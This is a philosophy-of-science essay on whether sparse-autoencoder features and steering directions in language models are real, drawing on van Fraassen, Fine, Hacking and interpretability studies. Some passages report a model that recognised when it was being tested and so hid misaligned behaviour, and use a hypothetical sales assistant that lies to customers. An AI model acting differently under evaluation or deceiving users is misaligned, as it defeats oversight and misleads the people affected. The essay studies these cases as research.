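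This seems to imply that practical reasons can be reasons for belief. Like pragmatist realists, who tie what is real to what works in inquiry, Quine lets practical considerations into all of science. But the ones he mentions are simplicity, reluctance to disturb what we already believe, and success in predicting experience. These are standards for judging a theory as a theory, so the refunds are as irrelevant for Quine as they were in Bayes' theorem.

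If a follower of Quine includes a deception feature in her best account of the sales assistant, she believes in that feature just as she believes in brick houses, and she is ready to revise both beliefs. She will find it harder to leave the encoding theory entirely open, because no test bears on the claim about the feature alone. If subtracting the direction does nothing in the next test, she might give up the feature, or she might blame the choice of layer or the assumption that a single direction carries all of the relevant information. Still, Quine allowed that some statements are more closely tied to particular experiences than others. A fall in the number of lies bears more directly on this feature than on superposition in general, so she can be more confident of the feature than of the encoding theory, though the difference will be one of degree.

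### Acceptance and belief

Quine thought that seriously using a theory involves believing it, and the usual definition of scientific realism contains the same idea. *Constructive empiricism* quotes van Fraassen's 1980 version of that definition, which includes the clause "acceptance of a scientific theory involves the belief that it is true". Van Fraassen rejects this clause in his own position, constructive empiricism.

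Van Fraassen holds that accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate, or right about everything observable, and committing oneself to working within it. Scientists who accept a theory let it guide their experiments and expect new theories to be compatible with it. They may remain agnostic about the unobservable things it describes, but they cannot coherently rely on a theory they believe is unreliable. Someone who merely accepts the claim "this model has a feature for deception" is committed only to believing that the model's observable behaviour is as it would be if the claim were true, and to planning further work accordingly.

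The reason for an attitude does not determine which attitude it is. Van Fraassen points out that a belief held for ulterior motives is still a belief. If a researcher comes to believe in the deception feature because the belief helps her career, she has not adopted the more modest attitude of acceptance. Van Fraassen also does not think that belief in unobservable things is irrational. He says that how far we go beyond our evidence is partly up to us, and that science does not require us to go as far as believing in such things.

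Horwich (1991), in *On the Nature and Norms of Theoretical Commitment*, replies that someone who is ready to rely on a theory to predict results, plan experiments and do similar work already believes it, so using a theory in these ways and believing it are not really two attitudes. If he is right, anyone who uses a theory in all these ways while claiming not to believe it misdescribes their own state of mind. Horwich also considers the fallback position that people do believe theories but have only pragmatic grounds for doing so. He argues that its defenders bear the burden of proof, and that its only possible rationale, that the data never single out one theory, is weak.

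*Acceptance without Belief* (1990) defends van Fraassen against the charge of incoherence. Van Fraassen identifies belief with subjective probability, and nothing in his position commits him to giving a high probability to every theory he accepts. Suppose a researcher considers three possibilities for how the network stores deception. She gives a 40 per cent probability to a single direction, 35 per cent to a curved surface and 25 per cent to something nobody has thought of. She builds her tools on the single-direction account because its mathematics is easiest. She is also 95 per cent sure that the tools will keep working for the company's purposes, because she expects them to work under any of the three. She can coherently use the single-direction account while thinking it is probably false.

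Horwich could reply that her doubts must affect what she does, and they do. She would fund an experiment that could separate the three accounts, and she would not certify the model as safe just because a dictionary of directions contains nothing dangerous. So she is not disposed to use the single-direction account for every purpose, which means that by Horwich's standard she does not fully believe it.

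The objection is much stronger against someone with no such reservations. Imagine an engineer who lets the deception feature trigger alarms, cites it to explain past lies, relies on it in languages that nobody has tested, and would bet on it at long odds, but says he doesn't believe the feature exists. It is hard to see what belief he still lacks. Van Fraassen would answer that a theory can be empirically adequate without being true, and that anyone who realises this can believe a theory is adequate without believing it is true. That shows such an attitude is possible, but not that this engineer has it. Interpretability researchers who leave the encoding theory open usually resemble the researcher with three accounts, but some are closer to the engineer about particular features, and Horwich would be right to call them believers in those features.

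Whether a researcher believes a theory or only finds it useful matters to other people. *Is Scientific Theory Commitment Doxastic or Practical* (2003) argues that people who commit to a theory generally believe it, and observes that the public treats science as a source of beliefs. If scientists did not believe the theories they accept, the public might be wrong to rely on them for beliefs. A safety inspector who reads that a model has a deception feature will probably assume the researchers believe it does. Researchers who only find it convenient to work as if the feature existed should tell the inspector.

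### What is observable in a network?

Van Fraassen's position depends on being able to say which parts of a theory concern observable things. He defines observation as perception without instruments. By this standard even light is unobservable, because we see lit tables and walls but never the light itself. He also asks us to think of microscopes, or at least electron microscopes, as devices that produce images, which are new observable things for our theories to account for, rather than as windows on to a hidden world. We can check a tree's reflection in water against the tree, but we can only postulate that a microscope's image matches something.

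Arguments about features concern whether a neural network uses a particular direction in its activations and what that direction stands for. Researchers have to infer both from experiments, even though anyone with access to the weights can print every activation. A more powerful instrument would not help, because the difficulty is not that features are too small to see. A constructive empiricist could accept the printout as observable and remain agnostic about the electric charges in the chip, but drawing the line at human perception does not help settle the dispute about features.

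Van Fraassen says that his position keeps its point if someone draws the line between observable and unobservable somewhat differently. One could count as observable whatever people can compute from a network's weights and inputs, including its outputs after an intervention. Acceptance would then be a bigger commitment, because anyone who accepts the theory of the deception feature would have to believe that subtracting the direction reduces the lies and that the intermediate activations are as the theory implies. They could still be agnostic about whether the direction represents deception or, say, a pushy style of selling, and about whether networks in general store things as the encoding theory describes. The gap between acceptance and belief therefore shrinks for claims about the vehicle but hardly changes for claims about the content.

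Van Fraassen's example of the rainbow fits features better. Two people looking at a rainbow see it in different places, and because its position depends on the observer's, it isn't a thing standing over the fields. But the observers aren't dreaming, since cameras record rainbows too, and the angle that relates the sun, the cloud and the eye is always 42 degrees. Van Fraassen calls rainbows "public hallucinations". If an SAE entry moved or disappeared whenever someone trained a new dictionary, we should likewise suspect that it isn't a thing, even if it were easy to print.

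### Fine's refusal of the extra question

Fine objects to drawing the boundary at all. As Rouse explains the objection, a boundary that philosophers impose is arbitrary, but if we let science decide what is observable, as van Fraassen does, the reasoning is circular. We need to know what is observable before we can know which parts of science to believe, yet we must already believe some parts of science to know what is observable. Even the printout raises this difficulty, because someone who trusts it as a record of the activations already believes a fair amount of computer engineering.

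Fine's alternative is the natural ontological attitude, which *And not anti-realism either* (1984) presents as neither realist nor anti-realist. Someone with this attitude accepts well-confirmed scientific results in the same way that we accept the evidence of our senses, and adds nothing to them. According to Fine, as quoted in Wisnewski's *Heidegger, Arthur Fine, and the Natural Ontological Attitude* (2013), realists add the claim that these results correspond to an external world, and anti-realists add an account of truth, concepts or explanation in terms of human beings. Fine advises us instead to "try to take science on its own terms".

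A speaker with this attitude who finds the evidence good enough will believe that the model has a feature for deception. She does not remain agnostic, as van Fraassen allows, or treat the claim as just a useful tool. The only thing she declines to say is whether the feature is real in some sense beyond the one in which tables are real.

Fine also argues, in a passage Wisnewski quotes, that the instrumental success of science needs no explanation beyond its instrumental reliability. This seems inadequate in the case of the sales assistant. Saying that subtracting the direction reliably reduces lies doesn't explain why it does. Later layers might use the direction in selecting an answer, or the subtraction might just make the model terse. Whether either is true is an ordinary question about the network, and Fine's attitude gives researchers every reason to pursue it.

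In a mature science, taking the subject on its own terms means deferring to settled standards, but interpretability does not yet have many. Researchers disagree about what a feature is, and they often ask whether a feature is real, meaning whether an SAE entry is just a by-product of the method. Fine's attitude allows this question, because it arises within the research, but does not answer it. Rouse also argues that a ban on all general interpretations of science looks like another general interpretation. Fine might then have to admit that he is offering a philosophical account and defend it as better than his rivals'.

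### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

"Pragmatic" is now also the name of a research programme. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda describes how the interpretability team at Google DeepMind moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, and he gives two cases that influenced him.

One example comes from Anthropic. Its tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model could detect when it was being tested. Researchers compared the model's activations for a prompt like "you're in a test" with those for a prompt like "you are talking to a real user". They then subtracted the difference from its activations as it ran, which made it less likely to treat a conversation as a test and made the tests usable again. Nanda stresses how simple this was, and says that the field's earlier goal of near-complete understanding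 of networks contributed nothing to it.

The other case is the work of Nanda's own team on SAEs. For the first half of 2024, the team tried to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, and Nanda thinks it learned little. It learned more by asking what SAEs were good for. SAEs were good at suggesting hypotheses that nobody had thought of, but simpler probes and steering vectors did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

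The team now starts from a long-term goal, such as stopping future models from recognising tests, and picks a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that should indicate progress towards the goal. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they look for an objective task that shows whether they have found anything. Nanda wants insights that are both true and useful, and he distinguishes the two. An objective task helps researchers avoid fooling themselves about what is true, and the choice of task is meant to ensure that what they learn is useful.

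This policy for choosing research problems is compatible with any view about what exists. A realist and a constructive empiricist could choose the same proxy task, subtract the same direction and report the same result. They could still disagree about whether the direction really stands for being tested or for something that often accompanies tests, such as an artificial-sounding prompt. The policy gives them no reason to settle this unless the answer would help with the goal.

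The relative failure of SAEs at detecting known concepts also does not show that the features in their dictionaries don't exist. A stethoscope is worse than a thermometer at detecting a fever, but that is no reason to doubt that heart murmurs exist. The result may still count a little against the narrower claim that dictionary entries are exactly the variables a network uses, because one might expect such variables to detect and control concepts at least as well as a probe does. Separately, it is a good practical reason to use a probe.

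*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post by yogesh, makes the most direct criticism of the programme. It distinguishes two ways to judge research: by how much understanding it produces, and by whether a method improves some chosen result, such as a reduction in deception. yogesh worries that when researchers try to use both measures, only improvement ends up counting. Work on a network's internals takes more resources than work that ignores them, but it is judged against those other methods on the same tasks. The projects that survive will be those that did best on the tasks, whether or not they taught anyone how the model works.

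The main example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, announced in May 2026, which train a language model to describe another model's activations in words. The blogger yogesh notes that Anthropic itself warned that the descriptions could include structure absent from the activation, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of a description. Yogesh concludes that the method provides no real understanding and may also be unreliable for safety. Yogesh raises a similar concern about activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's internal states and may be useful without explaining how the model works.

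This is a forecast about incentives, which yogesh supports with only these two examples. Nanda's team also leaves some room for work that leads to unexpected hypotheses. But practical reasons could displace evidential ones in this way even if no researcher confuses the two. If laboratories fund only the interventions that work, the published record will contain many directions that are useful for steering and few experiments on what those directions represent. Someone who read that record as a list of confirmed features would be mistaken, even if every result in it were correct.

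## Does steering a model with a feature show that the feature exists?

An experiment at Stanford convinced the philosopher Ian Hacking that electrons and positrons exist. Gelfert (2003), in *Manipulative success and the unreal*, quotes the resulting slogan, "If you can spray them, then they are real." The physicists were using a small superconducting ball of niobium to look for loose quarks, whose electric charge comes in thirds of an electron's. They suspended the ball in a magnetic field, changed its charge gradually, and checked where it passed from negative to positive. If that happened a third of an electron's charge away from zero, there had to be a quark on the ball. They lowered the charge by spraying the ball with electrons and raised it by spraying it with positrons, the electron's positively charged counterparts.

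The researchers who subtracted a direction from their sales assistant could use this slogan to argue that the direction must be real because they can use it to reduce lies.

### Electrons as tools

Hacking and Nancy Cartwright both defended entity realism in books published in 1983. Applied to the niobium ball, Hacking's argument runs roughly like this:

1. Experimenters know a few things that electrons do. For example, each one carries a fixed negative charge to wherever it lands.
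2. They use this knowledge to build a device that acts on something else, and the device usually does what they built it to do.
3. It could not work so regularly unless it emitted things with the causal powers that its builders relied on.
4. So the experimenters have good reason to believe in electrons, even if every detailed theory of electrons is wrong.

The most important fact about electrons, for Hacking, is that they have become tools. In *Experimentation and scientific realism*, a chapter of the 1983 book, Hacking says that experiments strongly support realism because experimenters manipulate unobservable things to investigate other parts of nature, not because they test hypotheses about those things. Someone who uses electrons to look for quarks no longer treats electrons as the uncertain part of the experiment.

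Cartwright reaches a similar conclusion through causal explanation. A law of physics can help explain something without being strictly true, but a cause can't explain anything unless it exists. If the arrival of positrons explains why the ball's charge rose, there were positrons. Cartwright also wants direct tests, in which experimenters change the cause and see whether the effect changes as it should.

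Both philosophers allow experimenters some knowledge of electrons without asking them to believe a general theory. Hacking calls the necessary facts "home truths", and Ruyant, in *Extracting Ontological Commitments From Experimental Practice*, explains that they need only cover, at a low level, what the entities can do. Ruyant adds that a causal theory of reference helps. On such a theory, the word "electron" refers to whatever produces certain effects in the laboratory, so physicists can keep talking about the same things after they change their minds about what those things are like.

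### Anyone can add a vector

Steering looks very similar, with a direction in place of the electrons and the model's behaviour in place of the ball. The home truths are modest facts such as "adding this vector makes the model write about coffee", and the encoding theory is left open.

The parallel is weaker than it looks because most steering experiments investigate the direction itself, whereas the Stanford physicists took electrons for granted and investigated quarks. Nanda gives an example that fits better. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less alert to tests, using it as a tool for finding out how the model otherwise behaves. But to interpret the results, they need to know what else the subtraction changes. If it also made the model careless, they might mistake carelessness for bad intentions.

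A more serious difference is that an experimenter can add any list of numbers to an activation, but can't spray something that doesn't exist. Gelfert quotes the philosopher Robert Nola's remark that manipulation is a "success term", meaning that one cannot manipulate the unreal. If he is right, adding a vector does not by itself count as manipulating a feature, because the experimenter supplied the vector. The experiment still has to show whether the network has a working part that the vector acts on.

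### How much theory does the experimenter need?

Many philosophers doubt that anyone can believe in an entity while suspending judgement on theories about it. David Resnik, whom Gelfert discusses, argues that nobody can reasonably claim to use something as a tool without evidence that it exists, and that part of this evidence must be that the thing explains something. On this view, Hacking's argument is an ordinary inference to the best explanation. Step 3 above certainly looks like one, although Hacking rejects such inferences and says that explanatory success is just "what makes our minds feel good".

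Another problem is that each spraying shows at most that something in the apparatus changed the ball's charge. To claim that electrons exist is to claim that the same kind of thing changed it each time. Gelfert cites Reiner and Pierson's objection that only a further inference can show that there is one kind "rather than two kinds or a thousand kinds". He compares the name "Jack the Ripper", which the London police used for whoever had committed a series of murders. If a different person had committed each one, the name would have referred to nobody.

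Hacking wanted a position between realism and anti-realism about theories, in which purely experimental grounds justify belief in entities. Massimi argues in *Non-defensible Middle Ground for Experimental Realism* (2004) that no such position is defensible. Bence Nanay, however, argues in *Entity realism and singularist semirealism* (2019) that entity realists can resist realism about theories, but only by adopting singularist semirealism, the view that science's claims about particular cases are true or false but its general claims are neither.

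For neural networks, the amount of theory needed depends on how the researcher describes the result. "We subtracted this vector and the model stopped refusing" requires only arithmetic and a count of refusals. "We removed the refusal feature" also requires a theory of how the network encodes refusal, which the word "feature" brings in. A colleague who thinks that refusal lies along a curved surface would say that the same subtraction pushed the activation off the surface. A researcher who is undecided about the encoding theory can still believe that some internal part of the network is responsible for refusals and that the vector acts on it, but should be more hesitant to say that the vector *is* that part.

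Other critics say that Hacking's criterion excludes too much. Dudley Shapere points out that astronomers have good evidence for gravitational lenses, which bend the light of distant objects, although nobody can use one to manipulate anything. Entity realists can answer that manipulation is sufficient for belief but not necessary. The problem hardly arises for neural networks, where researchers can overwrite any activation they like, so the greater danger there is that the criterion includes too much.

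### Holes in a semiconductor

Gelfert argues that manipulating something is not sufficient to show that it exists. In 1947 John Bardeen and Walter Brattain were trying to build an amplifier by pressing sharp metal contacts against a semiconductor. One contact accidentally ended up in the wrong place, and the device began to amplify, but only when the voltage had the opposite sign to the one they had planned. It behaved as if the contact were injecting positively charged particles.

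Physicists call these particles holes. A hole is a place where an electron is missing, which leaves the positive charge of the surrounding crystal unbalanced. When a neighbouring electron moves into the hole, the hole moves to where that electron was. Engineers inject holes and use them to control currents, so holes pass Hacking's test. But only electrons move through the solid, and experimenters knew this before anyone built a transistor.

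Holes are one of many kinds of quasi-particle, which are collective disturbances of many particles that behave like single particles. Another kind is the magnon, in which all the electrons' spins in a magnet tilt slightly, reducing the total magnetisation by as much as flipping a single spin would. Physicists have injected currents of spin-carrying quasi-particles from one material into another and used spin-polarised currents to reverse tiny magnets.

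Gelfert concludes that entity realists face a dilemma. If they accept quasi-particles, they contradict the basic truth that a solid contains only atoms and electrons. If they reject them, they need a theory to explain how electrons can behave like positive particles, called holes, and they have given up relying on such theories. They also can't just add holes to the list of real things, because no particular set of electrons makes up a given hole. The only candidate is the whole collection of around 10²³ electrons, which also supports every other quasi-particle in the solid.

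*Are quasi-particles real?* (2010), a physics blog post, agrees with Falkenburg's reply to Gelfert that quasi-particles are as real as the value of a share on the stock exchange. Live Science's *Are quasiparticles real?* treats the question as a matter of interpretation, because quasi-particles cannot exist outside their materials, but scientists can measure them and they behave like particles. Gelfert argues well that holes are not an extra ingredient of the solid, but concluding that there are no holes also requires assuming that only ingredients exist. A later section considers whether a useful pattern can be real without being an ingredient.

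Features are in a similar position to holes. The amount of a feature is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, and the same numbers determine the amount of every other feature at that layer, just as the same electrons give rise to both holes and magnons. By Gelfert's reasoning, a feature's direction would therefore not be an entity, and neither would a hole.

But a direction is much easier to identify than a hole. It is an exact vector that anyone with the model can find again, whereas nobody can say which electrons make up a hole. The doubt is whether the network itself uses that weighted sum as a unit, or uses a slightly different one that overlaps with the experimenter's vector. *Making the unreal real* reports that philosophers have recently added other criteria to manipulation, including countability and persistence. Persistence is a natural criterion for features, since researchers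 can retrain an SAE and see whether the same features return.

### Nanay on mental representations

In *Entity Realism About Mental Representations*, Nanay (2019) extends entity realism from physics to minds, applying it to the states that guide a person's hand towards a cup. Some psychologists and philosophers think they can explain such actions without representations, as a close interaction between senses and muscles. Nanay replies that we have reason to believe in a mental representation if it meets two conditions. Changes in it must directly influence behaviour (Criterion A), and those changes in behaviour must have no straightforward explanation as non-representational processing of sensory input (Criterion B).

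A sunflower bud turns to follow the sun, but it fails Criterion B because botanists can explain its movement entirely through the light that falls on it. Nanay contrasts this with an experiment on two British brands of matches, Swan Vestas and Scottish Bluebell. Swan Vestas boxes are normally 25 per cent larger. When the experimenters made a Scottish Bluebell box the size of a Swan Vestas box, people opened their hands less widely to grasp it than to grasp a real Swan Vestas box. They apparently combined what they saw with a memory of the brand's usual box size.

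Nanay finds another case harder still to explain without representations. You look at a cup, close your eyes and count to ten, and a friend tells you she has moved the cup ten centimetres to the left. You can still pick it up fairly well. To do so, you have to combine the cup's remembered position relative to your body with a distance you heard in words.

These conditions are useful for networks, although Criterion B needs care. The arithmetic already explains a network's output completely without mentioning representation, so on the strictest reading no network could represent anything. The sensible reading compares simple explanations. If a "coffee" feature merely responds to certain letters, it resembles the sunflower. If it responds to coffee in several languages and combines this with the rest of the sentence, the explanation based on letters fails.

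Nanay limits his conclusion to representations that guide movement and warns against extending it to beliefs and desires. He also leaves open whether the representation that guides a grasp stands for the cup, the goal or the movement. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, rejects Nanay's attempt to shift the debate from theory to experiment. Criterion B supports Drayson, because deciding that no simpler explanation will do means comparing explanations, which is theoretical work.

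### From the Golden Gate Bridge to coffins

In May 2024 Anthropic publicly demonstrated steering with an SAE feature. Its researchers had found an entry in a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they held it at a high level, the model brought up the bridge in almost any conversation. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes a less dramatic result from the same research. When asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model normally answered "Walk", but it answered "Walk across the bridge" when researchers held an entry for transit infrastructure at five times its maximum activity.

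Ronge and colleagues had no access to Claude's internals, so they tried to reproduce such results on Llama 3.1-8B, an open model, using a public SAE for each of its 32 layers. Each SAE's dictionary had about 32,000 entries, which another language model had labelled. Many of the basic results held up. One entry in layer 18, labelled as mentions of coffee, responded to coffee terms in English, German and Japanese. Its activity rose steadily across four sets of sentences, from physics to cappuccino. When asked to continue "My favorite drink is", the model wrote about margaritas and mojitos, but it wrote about coffee once the researchers added some of the coffee direction.

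Steering with other entries worked less well. The model normally continued "My favorite sport is" with baseball. An entry for tennis changed this to soccer at strength 1 and to tennis only at strength 2. An entry for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at strength 5 and hot tea at strength 6, and the grammar was deteriorating by strength 8. An entry for pigeons changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, but increasing the strength never produced a pigeon.

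Labels were also a poor guide to which entry to use. Layer 18 had five entries about coffee with slightly different labels, such as café culture or coffee's cultural significance. Ronge and colleagues drew up a list of ten terms for each label and measured how strongly all five entries responded to each list. The entry with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five lists. An entry in another layer, labelled as discussions of climate change, was active on more than 96 per cent of all text.

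Ronge and colleagues show that a label does not reliably predict what steering will do, but they chose their cases rather than sampling at random, so we cannot estimate from their results how often labels fail. They also compared steered text mainly with unsteered text, which makes some results hard to interpret. A language model chooses its words partly by chance, and any slight disturbance might switch it from baseball to soccer. If so, the soccer result is not evidence about the tennis entry.

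### Why adding a direction is not enough

Steering with a direction can succeed even if the network does not use that direction. Suppose a network has three-dimensional activations, and its later layers use only the first number to determine how much the output mentions coffee. The direction the network uses is then *u* = (1, 0, 0). One team steers with *v* = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and another with *w* = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Adding five units of *v* changes the activation by (3, 4, 0), and adding five units of *w* changes it by (3, 0, 4). Both raise the first number by 3, so both teams get the same increase in mentions of coffee, even though *v* and *w* are about 69 degrees apart and neither is the direction the network uses.

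Something like this seems to happen in real models. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied vectors made by subtracting the average activation for examples without some behaviour from the average for examples with it. Braun tested Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, and computed the vectors from prompts written in seven different ways. The resulting vectors for a given behaviour pointed in distinctly different directions but steered about equally well. At most one of them could be exactly the direction the network uses, and perhaps none was. Steering was less reliable when individual examples gave conflicting directions, and Braun suggests that a single direction is often a poor approximation to how the network represents the behaviour.

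Removal can distinguish *u* from *v* by its effect on coffee, although addition could not. In the invented network, with the activation (3, 0, 0), removing everything along *u* leaves a coffee reading of 0. Removing everything along *v* gives (1.92, −1.44, 0), so the reading falls only to 1.92. This also changes the second number, which may matter for something else.

Researchers also need to compare the direction with others of the same length. In Llama 3.1-8B, activations have 4,096 dimensions, and a random unit vector typically has a dot product of about 1/64 with any other. Adding five units of it would change the coffee reading by about 0.08, compared with 3 for *v*. If random vectors make the model mention coffee nearly as much as *v* does, the effect must come from disturbing the model in general. Random directions may be too weak a test, though, because real activations vary far more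 along some directions than others. A stricter test uses other directions that are present in the model's activations in similar amounts.

The strength of the intervention matters too. If the model uses the direction to represent an amount of something, slightly stronger steering should produce slightly more of the intended effect, at least until the model breaks down. The tennis entry fails this test unless the detour through soccer happened by chance. Researchers also need to measure side effects. Anthropic's researchers tested 29 features and found that moderate steering barely affected the model's score on a broad test of knowledge. Ronge and colleagues reply that steering with a feature that hardly influences the model would also leave the score almost unchanged, so researchers have to measure the intended effect and the damage together.

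### Removing features one at a time

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a removal experiment with controls of this kind in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*. They chose the simplest features they could find, those that respond to a single token, which is a word or word fragment that a language model reads and predicts. This makes the label easy to check, because removing a feature labeled "triangle" should lower the model's score for that token.

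They subtracted an entry's contribution from the activation wherever the entry was active, and measured the change in the token's logit, the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. As a control for each entry, they also removed a randomly chosen entry from the same dictionary that had roughly similar activity but was not a single-token feature. Removing the single-token features lowered the target's logit significantly more than removing the controls did in 178 of 208 layers, across seven pairings of a model with an SAE family.

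Cho and colleagues also tested whether their method of selection guaranteed this result. They had picked entries whose directions lay close to the vector that the model uses for the token as input, so removing them might lower the token's score whether or not the network used them as features. When they compared these entries with directions equally close to such vectors, the effect remained significant in eight of nine cases.

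The effects are often small, however. In the last quarter of Gemma-2-2B's layers, removing an entry from one family of dictionaries lowered the token's logit by 0.262 on average. If the other tokens' scores stay the same, this multiplies the token's odds by e^(−0.262), or about 0.77. In the first quarter, the average drop was 0.020, which cuts the odds by only 2 per cent, but early removals disturbed the layers that followed much more than late removals did. "Necessary" in the paper's title therefore means that the feature makes a difference, not that the model needs it to produce the token.

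Cho and colleagues also checked how far the token fell in the model's ranking of likely tokens, as read from the same layer. With the LlamaScope dictionaries, the token stayed within twice its previous rank for 96 to 98 per cent of features. For most of the GemmaScope dictionaries, the figure was between 62 and 71 per cent. Cho and colleagues call the LlamaScope features redundant, because other features make up for the missing one. This redundancy could come from the network, which may store the same information several times, or from the dictionary, which may have split one quantity among several entries so that deleting one leaves most of it in place. We can't tell which from this comparison, because the LlamaScope and GemmaScope dictionaries belong to different models.

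Cho and colleagues made a cleaner comparison within the same Gemma models, using 627 tokens for which two families of dictionaries both had features. Removing one family's feature for a token disturbed the later layers more than removing the other family's feature, so the two interventions were not equivalent even though the features had the same label. Someone who says that the model has "the feature" for a token therefore needs to say which vector they mean, and why that vector rather than the other should count as the feature.

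### A handle, a working part and a meaning

A direction is a causal handle if changing the activation along it reliably changes the output in a particular way. Good steering experiments establish this without needing a theory of how the network encodes information. They don't establish that the network uses the direction when nobody is intervening. In the invented network, *v* worked as a handle even though the network never used it. Removing the direction and comparing the effect with matched controls gives evidence that the network uses it. Finding no effect is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because other parts of the network may do the same job. Whether the direction means what its label says is a separate question.

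The entry that gave Ronge and colleagues their title shows that steering can work even when the label is wrong. The entry was labelled "references to coffee", but it also responded to "coffin". Given a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something, the model normally continued with "coffin". With the direction subtracted, it wrote "casket" instead, so the subtraction had removed the word but not the idea. The entry can evidently be used to steer the model, and the network may well use it too, but it seems to stand for the letters "coff". An experimenter who tested it only on sentences about drinks would have confirmed the label every time.

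A philosopher could accept this division and stop at the first two claims. Mace and Roskies discuss Frances Egan's position, which combines realism about the vehicles of representation with a pragmatic view of their content, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*. For the coffee entry, one could be a realist about the direction and choose between the labels "coffee" and "coff" according to which is more useful. But the choice is not entirely free, since only one of the labels predicted the result for the funeral sentence.

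Ronge and colleagues think that safety work should worry less about what features represent and more about whether researchers can predict the effects of changing them. They compare this with medicine, where regulators approve drugs on evidence from patients without requiring a full account of how each drug works. By that standard, the company with the dishonest sales assistant needs only a handle that works across many kinds of conversation and does little damage. Showing that the model has a *deception* feature requires other experiments. For example, the company could ask the assistant for a short story in which a character lies, and for an honest but pushy sales pitch. If subtracting the direction makes the pitch less pushy but the character still lies, "deception" is probably the wrong label, even though the assistant tells customers far fewer lies.

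## Do the same features return when the method is run again?

Blood platelets contain tiny structures called dense bodies. Biologists can detect them with both light and electron microscopes, which rely on very different physical processes. Hacking argued that this is a strong reason to believe dense bodies exist, because otherwise it would be an extraordinary coincidence for both instruments to show them. Unlike the argument about spraying electrons, this one does not require anybody to use dense bodies as tools.

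The strength of the argument depends on how independent the instruments are. Suppose each microscope shows a spot 80 per cent of the time when there is a dense body and 10 per cent of the time when there isn't, and that a biologist initially gives the dense body a probability of 10 per cent. One sighting raises this to 47 per cent. A second sighting raises it to 88 per cent if the two microscopes make their mistakes independently. If the second microscope always gives the same result as the first, the probability stays at 47 per cent.

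The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies to the argument. Scientists often build or calibrate an instrument so that it reproduces the results of another, in which case we should expect them to agree. Van Fraassen also holds that we can accept an explanation of the agreement without believing that it is true.

A researcher can try to detect a feature a second time in several ways. The smallest change is to retrain the SAE with a different random seed, the number used to generate its initial weights. This is like refocusing the same microscope on the same slide, while changing the dictionary size is more like changing the magnification. Using another SAE design, or a method with no dictionary, is closer to using a second microscope. Looking for the feature in another language model is a different test, because one model may have a feature that another lacks.

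An entry that returns when the method is run with a new seed has therefore passed only an easy test, but if it doesn't return, we need to know why.

### New seeds

The entries in a dictionary have no fixed order, so researchers have to match them by direction, usually with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A common rule counts two entries as the same feature if their similarity is at least 0.7. Random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are almost never that similar. But entries about 45 degrees apart still count as the same feature, so two entries that both match a third can be at right angles to each other.

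Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired each entry in one dictionary with a unique entry in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They did this once with the decoder directions and once with the encoder directions, which determine when an entry becomes active. They counted an entry as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

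Two dictionaries of about 33,000 entries each for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42 per cent of their entries. Dictionaries of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Across nine runs on Pythia 160M, about 35 per cent of a typical run's entries appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared entries were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its partner in the other run, which had a similarity to it of only 0.10, responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

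Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. With suitable design and training, they reached an average similarity of 0.80 between the matched entries of different runs. Some entries may still not have returned, since an average of about 0.80 could come from 70 per cent of entries matching at 0.97 and the other 30 per cent at 0.40.

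They also adapt a theorem about when only one dictionary is possible. If every activation is an exact sum of at most *k* entries, and no two different sums of this kind give the same activation, then sufficiently varied data determine the dictionary except for the order and scale of its entries. On artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* largest coefficients, recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.97.

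The number of examples in the theorem is *k* times the square of the number of ways to choose *k* entries from the dictionary. For 64 active entries out of 16,384, the number of examples has more than 360 digits. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not establish how many, or whether a real network's activations are exact sums of this kind.

### Larger dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 entries. They inserted entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction of activations got better or worse. It got better if the smaller dictionary had missed information that the new entries captured, and worse if the SAE now represented the same information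 twice.

Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, and entries of this kind tended to improve the reconstruction. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest dictionary had no similar entry. This shouldn't worry a realist, because a larger dictionary can pick up features that a smaller one misses.

Many of the other entries were finer versions of entries in the smaller dictionary, but some resembled several of its entries at once, as if the larger SAE had combined them. To investigate, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries, to express each one as a sum of more basic directions. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E.

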